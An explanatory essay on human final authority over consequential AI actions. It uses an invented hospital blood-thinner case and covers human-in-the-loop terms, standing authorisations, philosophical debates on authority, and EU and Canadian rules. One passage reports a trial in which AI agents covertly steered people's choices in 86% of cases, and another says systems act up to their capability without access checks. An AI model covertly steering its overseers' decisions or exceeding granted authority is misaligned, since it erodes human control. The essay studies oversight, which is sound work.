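# Who decides when AI recommends: human final authority over consequential AI actions

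## What does it mean for a person to have the final say over an AI system's action?

Human final authority over artificial intelligence (AI) means that an AI system may propose a consequential action, but a person keeps the right to accept, change or refuse it before it takes effect. A consequential action is one with serious or hard-to-reverse effects on people, such as a military strike, a dismissal or a refused treatment. Many laws, military policies and company rules require some version of this. However, their terms for it overlap, and the same phrase can cover both a doctor who weighs every case and a clerk who clicks a button.

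An invented hospital case helps distinguish the versions. A patient takes a blood thinner, which lowers the risk of clots and strokes but raises the risk of bleeding. An AI system reads the patient's record and lab results, recommends stopping the drug, and reports 97% confidence. It is connected to the hospital's ordering software, so it can technically enter the stop order itself. The patient may have a stroke if the drug is wrongly stopped, or bleed if it is wrongly continued.

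### From output to effect

Several steps separate the system's calculation from the withholding of the patient's dose. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) write them as a chain of inequalities: prediction ≠ recommendation ≠ decision ≠ execution. In their credit example, a model that scores an applicant differs in law and in risk from an agent (an AI system that can take actions through software) that declines the application and records the refusal in the file. In the hospital, what they call the decision is an authorisation, in which someone with the right to do so permits a specific action or a class of actions. A review can follow after the order is entered.

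| Step | In the hospital | Who could hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | An estimate of the patient's chance of a serious bleed | The system, or a doctor with a paper risk chart |
| Recommendation | "Stop the drug" | The system, a pharmacist, a junior doctor |
| Authorisation | Permission to stop it | The treating doctor, or a hospital committee that gave permission in advance |
| Execution | The stop order enters the record and the patient gets no further doses | The system, the doctor, a nurse |
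| Review | A check of the order afterwards, with power to reverse it | A pharmacist, a senior doctor |

Each step in a process can be automated to a different degree. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made a similar point about automation in general. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) summarises it, they separated gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and allowed a different level of automation in each. The hospital could leave authorisation entirely to a doctor and automate execution completely, so that the doctor clicks once and software does the rest. It could also let the system decide and have a nurse withhold the pills. A rule that requires only "human involvement" would accept both, although the nurse has no say in the decision.

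*Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a paper on decision-making in corporations, describes actions as a sequence of trigger, decision and execution, with possible controls on the decision and the execution. The trigger comes before the prediction and is easy to overlook. If the system picks which patients to look at, it makes no recommendation about those it never flags, so the doctor has nothing to refuse.

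Review is a weaker power than authorisation because it comes after the action. A pharmacist who finds the error the next morning can restart the drug but cannot undo a stroke that happened overnight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the European Union's own data protection authority, treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

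### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person approves. When the system recommends stopping the blood thinner, the patient keeps getting the drug until the doctor approves the change.

A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. In this case, the system enters the order to stop the drug, and the doctor gets a notice with a cancel button. She can still overrule the system, but doing nothing now has the opposite effect. If she is busy with another patient for three hours, the drug stops.

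When people are *out of the loop*, the system enters the order and nobody is assigned to watch. A doctor may or may not notice the order at the next ward round.

Not everyone uses the terms this strictly. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply the phrase to any process or design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making, which would include the doctor with the cancel button. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, require active, real-time human involvement for "in the loop" and reserve "on the loop" for low-risk work, such as a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes the difficult ones to a person. They add a third category, *human in command*, for people who hold ultimate authority over a system. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies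 or rejects the system's safety predictions, but that researcher could also be described as in the loop. The phrase "a human in the loop" in a policy is therefore not enough to establish whether the system must wait for a person before it acts.

Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that human review can delay urgent medical decisions. If the patient in the example is already bleeding, the three-hour wait in the doctor's queue is itself harmful.

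### Capability, authority and influence

The hospital system is able to enter the order, but that doesn't give it the right to. Bucci and Lu base their account on this difference in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a body that develops technical specifications for digital identity. They define capability as what a system is able to do and authority as the legitimate right to do it. On their account, an automated system generates no authority of its own and can exercise only what a person or institution that holds the right has granted.

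Among people, professional norms keep the two apart. A medical student who finds a ward computer logged in knows that this does not entitle him to prescribe. Software has no such norms to fall back on, and Bucci and Lu argue that without access controls and checks at the moment of action, a system will act up to the limit of what it can do. If the hospital wants the doctor to authorise, its ordering software has to reject any stop order that lacks her approval. A sentence in the policy manual won't do it. The 97% doesn't help the system here either, since, as *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) puts it, a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. (Whether the number deserves belief is a further question, one of calibration: how well stated confidence matches the observed share of correct outputs.)

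Authority also comes in pieces. Darapaneni and colleagues express an agent's authority informally as

Authority = data access + inference rights + tool rights + action rights,

where the plus signs mean that the sets of permissions combine, not that anyone adds numbers. In the hospital these are the right to read the record, to draw conclusions about bleeding risk, to use the ordering software, and to stop a drug. A hospital could grant everything except the last, and the system would then draft orders for a doctor to sign. The formula is the writers' own proposal and, by their account, no standard yet defines it. Zheng and colleagues likewise tie authority to particular actions, so that the right to propose, the right to approve and the right to stop can sit with different parties.

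*Influence* is the power to shape what the person with authority chooses. A system can have a lot of influence even if it isn't connected to the ordering software.

Some of that influence comes from how a system presents the choice. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which an AI system ranks the candidates. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it means opening each candidate's full scored record. The people who make the final choice exercise real judgement, but only among the candidates who cleared the ranking threshold. On the ward, the screen might offer "stop" as a single click and leave out "lower the dose".

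Information can also be lost before it reaches the person who decides. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a chain in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves. Even though each does competent work, the executive can still approve with too little information, because assumptions, doubts or dissent were weakened or lost between stages. Similarly, the doctor might receive a one-line recommendation that omits the age of the blood sample it was based on.

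### Formal authority with little influence

The doctor may be the only person who can stop the drug and still have almost no influence on the outcome. Economists describe this as a gap between formal and real authority. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) draws on Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 article on this distinction in organisations for the general rule that when agents prepare the options and recommendations, the principals who approve them tend to ratify what the agents propose. The paper also cites a recent trial in which, in 86% of cases, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. Measuring the agent's influence requires comparing that figure with how often people would have chosen the same option unaided.

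Incentives also favor accepting the recommendation. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI in several industries, distinguishes workplaces where evaluating and overriding the output is normal professional practice from those where staff must justify any departure from it. Staff may have the same formal right to refuse in both, but refusing is harder in the second. The EDPS describes a related fear among operators, that they will override the system and it will turn out to have been right. A doctor who continues the blood thinner and sees her patient bleed will have to explain why she ignored a 97% recommendation. If she stops it as recommended and the patient has a stroke, she can at least cite the recommendation.

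The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Their frequent agreement with it doesn't show whether they were using their own judgment. Officers who judged well would often agree with a good tool, but so would officers with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or without looking for any.

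To make approval more than a formality, Zheng and colleagues ask that the person be able to inspect the evidence and the objections to it, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds that the human choice must actually shape the outcome. If the doctor clicks "refuse" and the system enters the same stop order again an hour later, she does not have the final say.

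*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) points out that a human can be nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the available options, the model's behaviour and the limits on its use. The paper is about armed forces, but a hospital is in much the same position when a vendor's update changes which patients its AI system flags.

### Permission in advance, and decisions nobody may give away

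So far the doctor has approved, or failed to approve, one order for one patient. A *standing authorisation* is permission given in advance for a defined class of actions, so no one has to approve each case. Suppose the hospital's drug committee allows the system to withhold the next dose of a blood thinner when a named laboratory value passes a set limit. The rule covers only adults without an artificial heart valve, and the system may withhold the dose for at most twelve hours, after which a doctor must review the case. The system can then act at three in the morning without asking a doctor, under permission that people gave weeks earlier for a whole class of patients.

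*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes the change as a step between two levels. In "act with approval", each consequential action needs explicit human approval. In "bounded autonomous", the agent carries out a defined class of such actions within an approved mandate and escalates at defined boundaries. A higher level does not permit an agent to expand its own privileges. If a patient has an artificial valve, the committee's permission does not cover stopping the drug, however strong the case for stopping it may look.

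Bucci and Lu describe three features that keep such a grant from spreading: a scope narrower than the grantor's own authority, a duration or end condition, and a way to revoke it that the system checks when it acts, not only when it starts up. They also describe how software can record a sound grant incompletely. The committee's decision has conditions and a purpose, but the digital credential that represents it in the ordering software may record only that the system is allowed to withhold blood thinners. The system can then act as its credential permits and still depart from what the committee meant.

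Standing authorisation means that someone gave the system permission in advance, while being on the loop means that someone is watching it act. The two are easy to confuse because both let the system act without waiting for a person. A system that nobody authorised to stop a patient's drugs acts without authority even if a doctor is watching the screen.

A *non-delegable decision* is one that its holder may not hand to an AI system, however capable the system is. This is stricter than requiring a person's approval. If a rule only requires a doctor to approve each stop order, the committee can later replace it with a standing authorisation, but it has no power to do so if the decision is non-delegable. The doctor can still ask for the system's recommendation, and the definition doesn't forbid her from passing the decision to a colleague. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), which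 is about governments, applies the idea to decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, produce irreversible consequences or need contextual moral judgement. It requires these decisions to have a human agent who is present in the act of deciding, accountable for the decision and traceable to it. A committee that gave a standing authorisation weeks earlier would not meet this requirement because, although accountable and traceable, it would not be present.

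Requiring a human to make a decision does not stop an AI system from influencing it. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they will reserve for humans regardless of how capable their agents become, but also warn that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision.

### Whether authority should follow performance

There are two broad positions on how much of the final say people should keep. One is human sovereignty, the claim that final authority over some decisions belongs to people however well AI performs. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* takes this position on a core set of decisions it reserves for people. *Human-controllable AI* comes close by asking that people keep the ability to reject or alter AI outputs wherever life, safety or social justice is at stake. Defenders of human sovereignty appeal more to legitimacy and accountability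 than to accuracy.

On the other position, authority should follow demonstrated performance. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) collects evidence that this side relies on: algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, recent systems can make better diagnoses than many doctors, and an error found in an algorithm is sometimes easier to correct than the same error in a person. Delegation need not be all or nothing either. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) writes the executed action as a weighted mix,

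u_exec = α · u_AI + (1 − α) · u_ref,

where u_AI is the system's recommendation, u_ref is the recommendation of an independently validated reference process, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the organisation can adjust over time. If the system proposes 2 milligrams of a drug and the reference process 4, an α of 0.75 gives 2.5. Stopping a drug has no such midpoint, so for the blood thinner the nearest equivalent would be a standing authorisation whose class of patients grows or shrinks with the system's record.

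People on both sides would deny a poor system access to the ordering software. They would disagree about a system that has made fewer harmful errors than the hospital's doctors across many thousands of patients. If authority depends on performance, that record is a reason to let the system act alone in the cases where it has done well. Those who think this decision belongs to people would still leave the authorisation with the doctor, but would want her to consider the system's recommendation carefully because of its record.

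It is not always clear which position a text takes. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, argues under the heading of human sovereignty that it is unreasonable to let an algorithm have the final say on certain kinds of problem. This is partly because these systems prove inadequate where a decision depends on ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences, as in the courts. That reason is about performance, so someone who holds the second position could accept it today and drop it if systems improved.

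## Why is an AI recommendation not an authorisation?

"Stop the drug" can be advice or an order. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people often confuse the two because both are phrased in the imperative. He defined a command as telling someone to do something with no reason given beyond the speaker's will. Counsel, or advice, comes with reasons based on the hearer's benefit. For Hobbes, a person can have a duty to obey a command, for instance because he has formally promised to, but not to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it is his own. If he does promise to follow it, the counsel becomes a command.

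On this account, the system that recommends stopping the blood thinner is a counsellor. The hospital's drug committee could order staff to follow the system's recommendations, but their duty to do so would then come from the committee. The system would still be a counsellor if it performed better. Hobbes held that where infallible rules exist, as in geometry, all the experience in the world cannot equal the advice of a person who has learned the rule, but he still called that advice counsel.

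Hobbes also distrusted exhortation, or forceful advice, because he thought an adviser who pushes hard usually has an interest of his own. Requiring the doctor to dismiss a pop-up three times before she can continue the drug puts much the same pressure on her, and the interest behind it would be the vendor's or the hospital's.

Hobbes's argument has a gap, though. He leaves the hearer free because the hearer suffers the consequences of a bad choice. That reasoning fits a patient who turns down treatment, but not a doctor whose patient could have a stroke if the doctor ignores a good recommendation.

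Philosophers now make this distinction without relying on who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgement gives others reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give others reason to act. It also describes *normative powers*, abilities to change people's rights and duties by following some procedure. For example, someone who agrees to let a neighbour use her ladder gives him a permission he lacked.

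Authorising an action means using a power to change what someone is permitted to do. The nurse may withhold the dose only after the doctor signs. If the AI system raises its estimate of the risk of a serious bleed from 10% to 30%, staff have more reason to think that the drug should stop, but the nurse still may not withhold it without the doctor's signature.

Organisations can start treating recommendations as authorisations without anyone deciding to. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, describes how an advisory tool becomes a benchmark, which then quietly governs the decision. A tool suited to triage (sorting cases by urgency) may end up deciding cases, which it may not be suited to do. His analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

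### The case for deferring to the better judge

None of this explains how anyone comes to have authority, and one influential explanation seems to give it to any sufficiently accurate system. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz considers what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is the *normal justification thesis*. It holds that someone normally has authority over another person if that person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, people already have reason to pay a fair share towards common goods, and a tax authority helps them do so by setting the amount.

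Raz adds that a legitimate directive is a *pre-emptive* reason, which replaces some of the subject's other reasons instead of being weighed against them. When a manager assigns a task, an employee should no longer weigh whether another task would be more efficient. The directive doesn't replace every reason, so the employee can still refuse because the task is dangerous.

It might make sense for the doctor to let the system's recommendation replace her own reasons, as an invented example shows. Suppose she and the system each judge the same 1,000 blood-thinner cases, where the right answer is either "stop" or "continue". The system gets 950 right and the doctor 850. They disagree in 140 cases, of which the system is right in 120 and the doctor in 20. If she always follows the system, 950 patients get the right decision. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, without being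 able to tell which ones she has right, on average she corrects 10 of the system's errors and adds 60 of her own, so the total falls to 900.

This yields an argument against human sovereignty:

1. The doctor ought to do what is best for her patients.
2. She would do this more often by following the system than by judging for herself.
3. If someone would comply better with her own reasons by following a source of directives, that source has authority over her, and its directives replace her own reasons.
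4. So the system has authority over the doctor, and she should do as it recommends.

The argument is hard to dismiss because it relies only on aims the doctor already has. She doesn't need to care about efficiency or the hospital's budget to accept it. If it is sound, her final authority allows her to treat up to 100 more patients wrongly.

### Being right and having the right

The doctor may know something the system doesn't. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. He worries that users of an opaque system with a good record will assume its output already takes into account whatever they know. He would have users treat the output as a weighty reason alongside their own. In his view, they should withhold or revisit deference if the case lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, if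 there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees, or if they have reasons the system plausibly did not take into account.

In the invented example, suppose the doctor has such reasons in 15 of the 140 disagreements, perhaps because she spoke to the patient's family, and she is right in 12 of those 15. If she overrides the AI only in those 15 cases, the number of correct decisions rises from 950 to 959. So complete deference is not the best policy even if only accuracy matters.

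But Lange still thinks the doctor should defer to the system by default. She should follow it in the other 125 disagreements, and there would be fewer than 15 exceptions if the system received the same information. Lange also says that AI systems lack signs of failure such as hesitation, though a well-calibrated confidence score could partly supply them. His account gives the doctor good reason to stay alert, but not the right to make the final decision.

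Other critics reject premise 3. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the benefit of treating someone as an authority is the wrong kind of reason for thinking he is one. His best-known example is a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following his every instruction. The adviser still has no standing to demand that she obey, and she isn't accountable to him if she refuses.

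Raz replies that a duty to follow a directive need not be a duty *owed to* whoever issued it. A defender of his theory could also say that the adviser's instructions are conditional, because the client may choose not to pursue money at all.

Unlike an adviser's client, who may stop caring about her returns, a doctor must keep caring about her patient's health. If she ignores a reliable recommendation for no good reason, she wrongs the patient, and she answers for it to the patient and the hospital, not to the AI system. Even if she had a duty to follow the system in nearly every case, its recommendations would not be authorisations. Similarly, a surgeon who ignores a radiologist's report may be negligent, but that does not give the radiologist the power to order the operation.

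Raz's test has stranger results than this. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano adapts a case from Bernard Williams in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he would run it worse than any other candidate. He slows production more by following Nazi orders than he would by acting on his own judgement, so the test implies that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams, whose proposal is also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would add that an authority must be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing other people's duties. Testing could show that a hospital system is trustworthy in the relevant sense, but it's much less clear what would show that software recognises a responsibility. Adams's reply therefore depends on unsettled questions about machine minds.

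Anyone who makes a public decision also needs a source for their right to decide for others. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, because it cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this objection as stronger than the complaint that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command. An algorithm that decided bail better than every judge would resemble the expert dictator if it began issuing orders without being given the power to do so. However, a parliament could grant that power by statute, subject to any legal rules that stop officials from delegating their powers. Hershovitz's objection concerns where the permission comes from and leaves open whether to give it.

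Raz's own reply goes further. Under his *independence condition*, a better judge lacks authority over matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might pick better friends for someone than he would, but the choice should still be his. The same applies to how a patient weighs risks. Patients may differ over whether they fear a stroke or bleeding more, and so over how much risk of bleeding they accept. A system's record of correct predictions can't show which of them is right. But the condition protects the *patient's* choice, so it limits the doctor's authority as much as the system's.

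### Who answers for the harm

Many people want a human to authorise consequential actions so that somebody is responsible when they go wrong. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* defines accountability as an obligation to explain oneself to a forum that can question and evaluate what one did. The philosophical argument that connects it with authority starts with Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn:

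1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge of what produced it and enough control over it.
2. A learning machine acts on patterns that nobody wrote, and its makers and operators cannot predict everything it will do.
3. So some of its harmful acts lie outside anyone's control.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
5. So nobody is responsible for those harms. This is the *responsibility gap*.

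The argument so far only describes a problem. To support a rule about human authority, it also needs the premise that nobody should take a consequential action for which no one could answer. Robert Sparrow defends such a premise for war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that fighting justly requires someone who can be held responsible for deaths, and considers three candidates. The programmers cannot control the choices of a weapon that learns and decides for itself. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible for choices that were not hers. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

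Steps 2 and 3 are the weakest. The drug committee cannot predict which patient the system will fail, but it can know from testing that the system fails about one patient in a thousand. Committees already approve drugs with rare fatal reactions, and they answer for judging the risk acceptable even though they could not have predicted who would die. Sparrow's argument also requires a weapon autonomous enough that its choices are not the commander's, but too simple to be blamed for them. It isn't obvious that a system that withholds doses under a written rule falls in that narrow range.

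A second difficulty with reading the argument as requiring a doctor's signature on every order is that Step 1 applies to the doctor too. If she has forty seconds and a one-line summary, she doesn't have the knowledge or control that responsibility requires, and blaming her would make her a scapegoat. The argument supports giving control to people who understand the system, whatever their place in the process.

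### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The campaign group Article 36 had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based two conditions for systems on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for what they do through a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

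The *tracking* condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The hospital could check this by changing one detail at a time in a test record. The recommendation should change if the patient has an artificial heart valve, which makes stopping the drug far more dangerous, or if she has said she accepts the risk of bleeding. If the valve is mentioned only in a scanned letter that the system cannot read, the system fails the condition for that patient, even if a doctor approves every order.

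*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can and cannot do and her own moral responsibility for its effects. The pharmacist who chairs the drug committee could meet this condition if she knows how often the system errs and which patients the tests left out. The doctor on the ward may not, because doubts and assumptions can be lost before a recommendation reaches her. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* calls this shortfall the *formation–authorisation gap*.

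The theory therefore separates control from approval. A system that acts overnight without asking anyone could satisfy both conditions if it has a carefully limited standing authorisation, and one that waits for a person to click could still fail both. Tracking is hard to apply, however, because people's reasons conflict. The manager may want a bed free by the evening, the doctor may want to avoid a complaint, and the patient may want to go home without having a stroke. Testing the software can't determine whose reasons the system should respond to, so someone has to decide.

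### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a defence of human judgement that would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to face judgement themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant. A machine could return the same verdict, but it could never change places with the accused. On their view, if machines decided such cases, equal citizens would no longer be governing one another.

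The argument is appealing, and unlike the others it explains why a person should judge *this* case as well as write the rule for it. But human institutions only partly meet its requirement of reversibility. An immigration officer who is a citizen by birth will almost certainly never face deportation, and a male judge will never seek an abortion. If these people may judge anyway, a looser kind of reversibility must be enough. A defender of the argument then has to explain why a machine deployed by fellow citizens doesn't meet that looser standard, given that the members of the parliament that authorised it could have their own cases decided by it.

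The argument is also incomplete without a reason why reversibility matters. If the reason is that vulnerable judges take more care or show more mercy, that is a claim about results, which researchers could test, and a machine might do better. If reversibility is valuable in itself, keeping human judges for its sake harms the people they misjudge. An innocent defendant might well prefer a lower chance of conviction to a juror's fellow feeling. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

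The argument barely applies to the hospital example, because stopping a blood thinner is a judgement about a patient's body, not about her as a citizen. It would apply more to deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed.

### The Non-Delegable Core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* makes the strongest claim. Its tenth principle, the Non-Delegable Core, holds that governments cannot legitimately delegate the four kinds of decision described earlier to algorithmic systems "regardless of technical capability". A public hospital's decision to detain a psychiatric patient and treat her by force would be a governing decision, whereas ordinary prescribing is not.

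The paper contrasts its principle with that of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. A better system might overcome that objection. The Non-Delegable Core rests on who can bear responsibility rather than on the quality of the output, so it requires a human agent to be present in the act of deciding. The paper also holds that better systems make the problem worse, because people are less able to meaningfully second-guess them and face more pressure to defer.

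The paper's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices. Officials gradually removed human review from the scheme. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case is good evidence that accountability can be lost when human review is removed, but it tells us little about highly capable systems because Robodebt relied on a crude averaging of people's incomes.

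The paper answers three objections. The first is that decisions made under rules written by people are human decisions. The paper replies that nobody can fully specify decisions in the core in advance, so writing the rules is not the same as making the decision. The second is that one AI system could check another. The paper replies that this makes the chain of authorisation longer without ending it in a person. The third, which the paper considers the strongest, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. The paper concedes this, but replies that these gains improve what a system does without settling who is accountable for it.

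The answer about rules works for core decisions that are reserved for humans because they need contextual moral judgement, which by definition is hard to write down. It doesn't obviously work for those reserved because their consequences are irreversible. For example, the consequences of closing a floodgate can be irreversible, but engineers can still state exactly when it should close.

The demand that a person be present for each decision is harder to defend than the demand that someone be accountable for it. The paper describes the older arrangement in which a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under her authority, including thousands she never saw. For harms that only appear across many decisions, such as the combined effect of millions of choices about what to remove from a social network, it asks for continuous monitoring by an institution rather than a person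 in each decision. So it accepts in both cases that someone can answer for a decision without being present. A defender could reply that the minister's civil servants were people, so a person still made each decision. That would be a reason to have people judged by people, which is a different claim from the one about accountability.

Of the arguments above, only role-reversible judgement directly supports that requirement. For Hobbes, a promise can turn counsel into command, and Darwall's objection shows only that expertise alone doesn't create authority. The responsibility argument requires someone who is answerable for the decision, and a committee can fill that role. The independence condition can rule out delegation by anyone except the person whose choice it is, but it reserves the choice for that person, not for an official. So the Non-Delegable Core is most plausible for decisions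 in which the state judges a citizen, such as criminal punishment, and least plausible where the only reason for including a decision is that the action can't be undone.

### What accuracy would change

Suppose a system made one harmful error in 100,000 cases, far fewer than any doctor or official. Some arguments for human authority would then lose their force. Others would still apply, but a standing authorisation could meet them without a person approving each case.

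| Argument | With a far more accurate system | Could a standing authorisation meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person knows things that the system missed | Lapses wherever the system's accuracy reflects access to the same information | Yes, with exceptions for unusual cases |
| Advice carries no right to command | Survives | Yes, if someone with the right grants it |
| The choice belongs to the person affected | Survives | Only if that person agrees |
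| Someone must answer for the harm | Survives, though there is less harm to answer for | Yes, if those who grant it understand the risks and accept responsibility |
| The system must track people's moral reasons | Survives, but accuracy on the right goals would help to satisfy it | Yes |
| Those who judge should be liable to face judgement | Lapses if the aim is better judgement, survives if reciprocity matters in itself | No, if each case needs a judge who could change places with the person judged |

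In the blood thinner case, the argument for requiring the doctor's approval of each order is therefore weaker than the argument for requiring the patient's consent. The doctor's approval is valuable while she catches errors that the system misses, but a sufficiently accurate system would remove that reason for requiring it. The patient's claim to choose between a risk of bleeding and a risk of stroke holds however accurate the doctor or the system is.

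## Which civilian decisions do governments reserve for people?

Governments seldom state which argument for human authority they accept, but their rules show how they divide decisions between people and AI. Some rules require a person to make the final decision before anything happens. Others require only human oversight, which lets the system decide case after case as long as someone can step in.

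Maria, an invented applicant, has a back injury and claims a monthly disability benefit. An AI system reads her medical file and work history and recommends refusing the claim. Whether a person has to agree before the refusal takes effect depends on where Maria lives.

### A power to overrule in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier systems, would treat this system as high-risk. Nowak (2026) points out in *AllotNet*, a preprint on allocating humanitarian aid, that the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits.

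The Act's rule on human oversight binds the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. These overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

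A benefits agency could comply with Article 14 and still let the system refuse Maria's claim. An officer would need the power to reverse the refusal, but he wouldn't have to open her file before the letter went out. A person on the loop is enough. (EU data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.)

The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The provider has broken Article 14 if the software offers no way to reverse a refusal, but the agency has broken Article 26 if the software allows reversal and a manager forbids the officer to use it.

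Neither article sets a minimum time per file or a maximum number of files per officer. An agency that gave one officer 3,000 refusals a week to oversee would have to argue that he could do so effectively, which is the standard in Article 14.

The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, the deployer's duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including Maria's. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

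### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the Act comes closer to reserving a decision for people. It covers remote biometric identification systems, which pick people out at a distance, for instance by comparing a face on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

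The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply copies the first catches no additional false matches. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, catches 80% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated. One reviewer then lets 20% through, and two let through 4%.

The requirement that two people confirm a match doesn't apply when the system finds no match. The two people confirm only that the system has identified the right person, and someone else may decide what to do about that person.

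The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the double check may be missing where a mistake does the most damage.

Police face a different limit when they search recorded footage, for example when they look for a burglary suspect's face in a week of video from a railway station. Article 26(10) requires them to request authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding, before the search or within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data. They don't need authorisation to identify an unknown suspect from an image of the person's face, provided the search is based on objective facts directly linked to the offence.

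Even after a lawful search, police may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone *solely* on the match. The judge therefore controls whether the system may run, and the police remain responsible for what they do with the result. This protection is weak because Article 26 sets no minimum amount of further evidence, so a match plus the fact that the man lives nearby could be enough.

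### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government assigns the final decision according to how much harm the decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that makes or assists an administrative decision about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* expressly includes systems with a human in the loop, so the directive still applies when an officer signs at the end.

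The directive has four impact levels. The table applies them to Maria's claim, using the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may decide her claim | Who must approve use of the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system | Nobody specified |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system | Nobody specified |
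| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The deputy head, who runs the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The harm from losing a monthly income is ongoing and can be hard to reverse. If Maria loses her flat because she can't pay the rent, a later back payment won't get it back. So her claim looks like level III, where the directive also requires people to intervene at specific points before the final decision.

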